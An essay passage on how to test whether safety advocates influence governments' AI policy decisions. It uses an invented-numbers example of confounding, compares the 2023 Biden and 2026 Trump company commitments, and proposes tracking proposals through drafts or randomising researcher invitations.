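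Comparing meetings with and without safety advocates would be misleading, because the same government decides both whom to invite and what to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments hold 100 meetings on AI. Hosts who care about safety hold 50 of them and invite safety researchers to 40. Hosts who don't care hold the other 50 and invite researchers to 10. Hosts who care adopt a safety measure 60% of the time and the others 10% of the time, whoever attends. Safety measures would then be adopted at 50% of the meetings with researchers and 20% of those without, even though the researchers' attendance had no effect.

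The 50 meetings with researchers would then produce 25 safety measures, 24 of them from hosts who already cared. The 50 meetings without researchers would produce 10. An observer would conclude that inviting researchers raised the success rate from 20% to 50%, even though it had made no difference.

A fair test of advocates' influence would compare meetings where the hosts' aims were as similar as possible. The two American sets of voluntary commitments are only partly comparable. Four of the seven companies that made promises to the Biden White House in July 2023 also signed Trump's 2026 accord. The Biden administration had met civil rights and consumer groups that summer, and its text included research on bias and privacy, which Trump's does not. But Biden wanted those subjects in the text and Trump has attacked them, so the comparison cannot separate the groups' influence from the presidents'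 opinions.

It would be better to follow individual proposals through a single process. Researchers could list what safety advocates, rights groups and companies each asked for, then check successive drafts to see which requests survived and who was present when they changed. They would have to include proposals that failed, and check a year or two later whether anyone had kept the promises. A government planning 20 similar consultations could even run an experiment by inviting an independent safety researcher to ten of them, chosen at random, and asking people who did not know which ten to judge the results.

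The Super Intelligence Force could easily provide a little evidence of this kind. It has separate committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. If it published who each committee met and what those people asked for, anyone could compare the requests with its recommendations in February.
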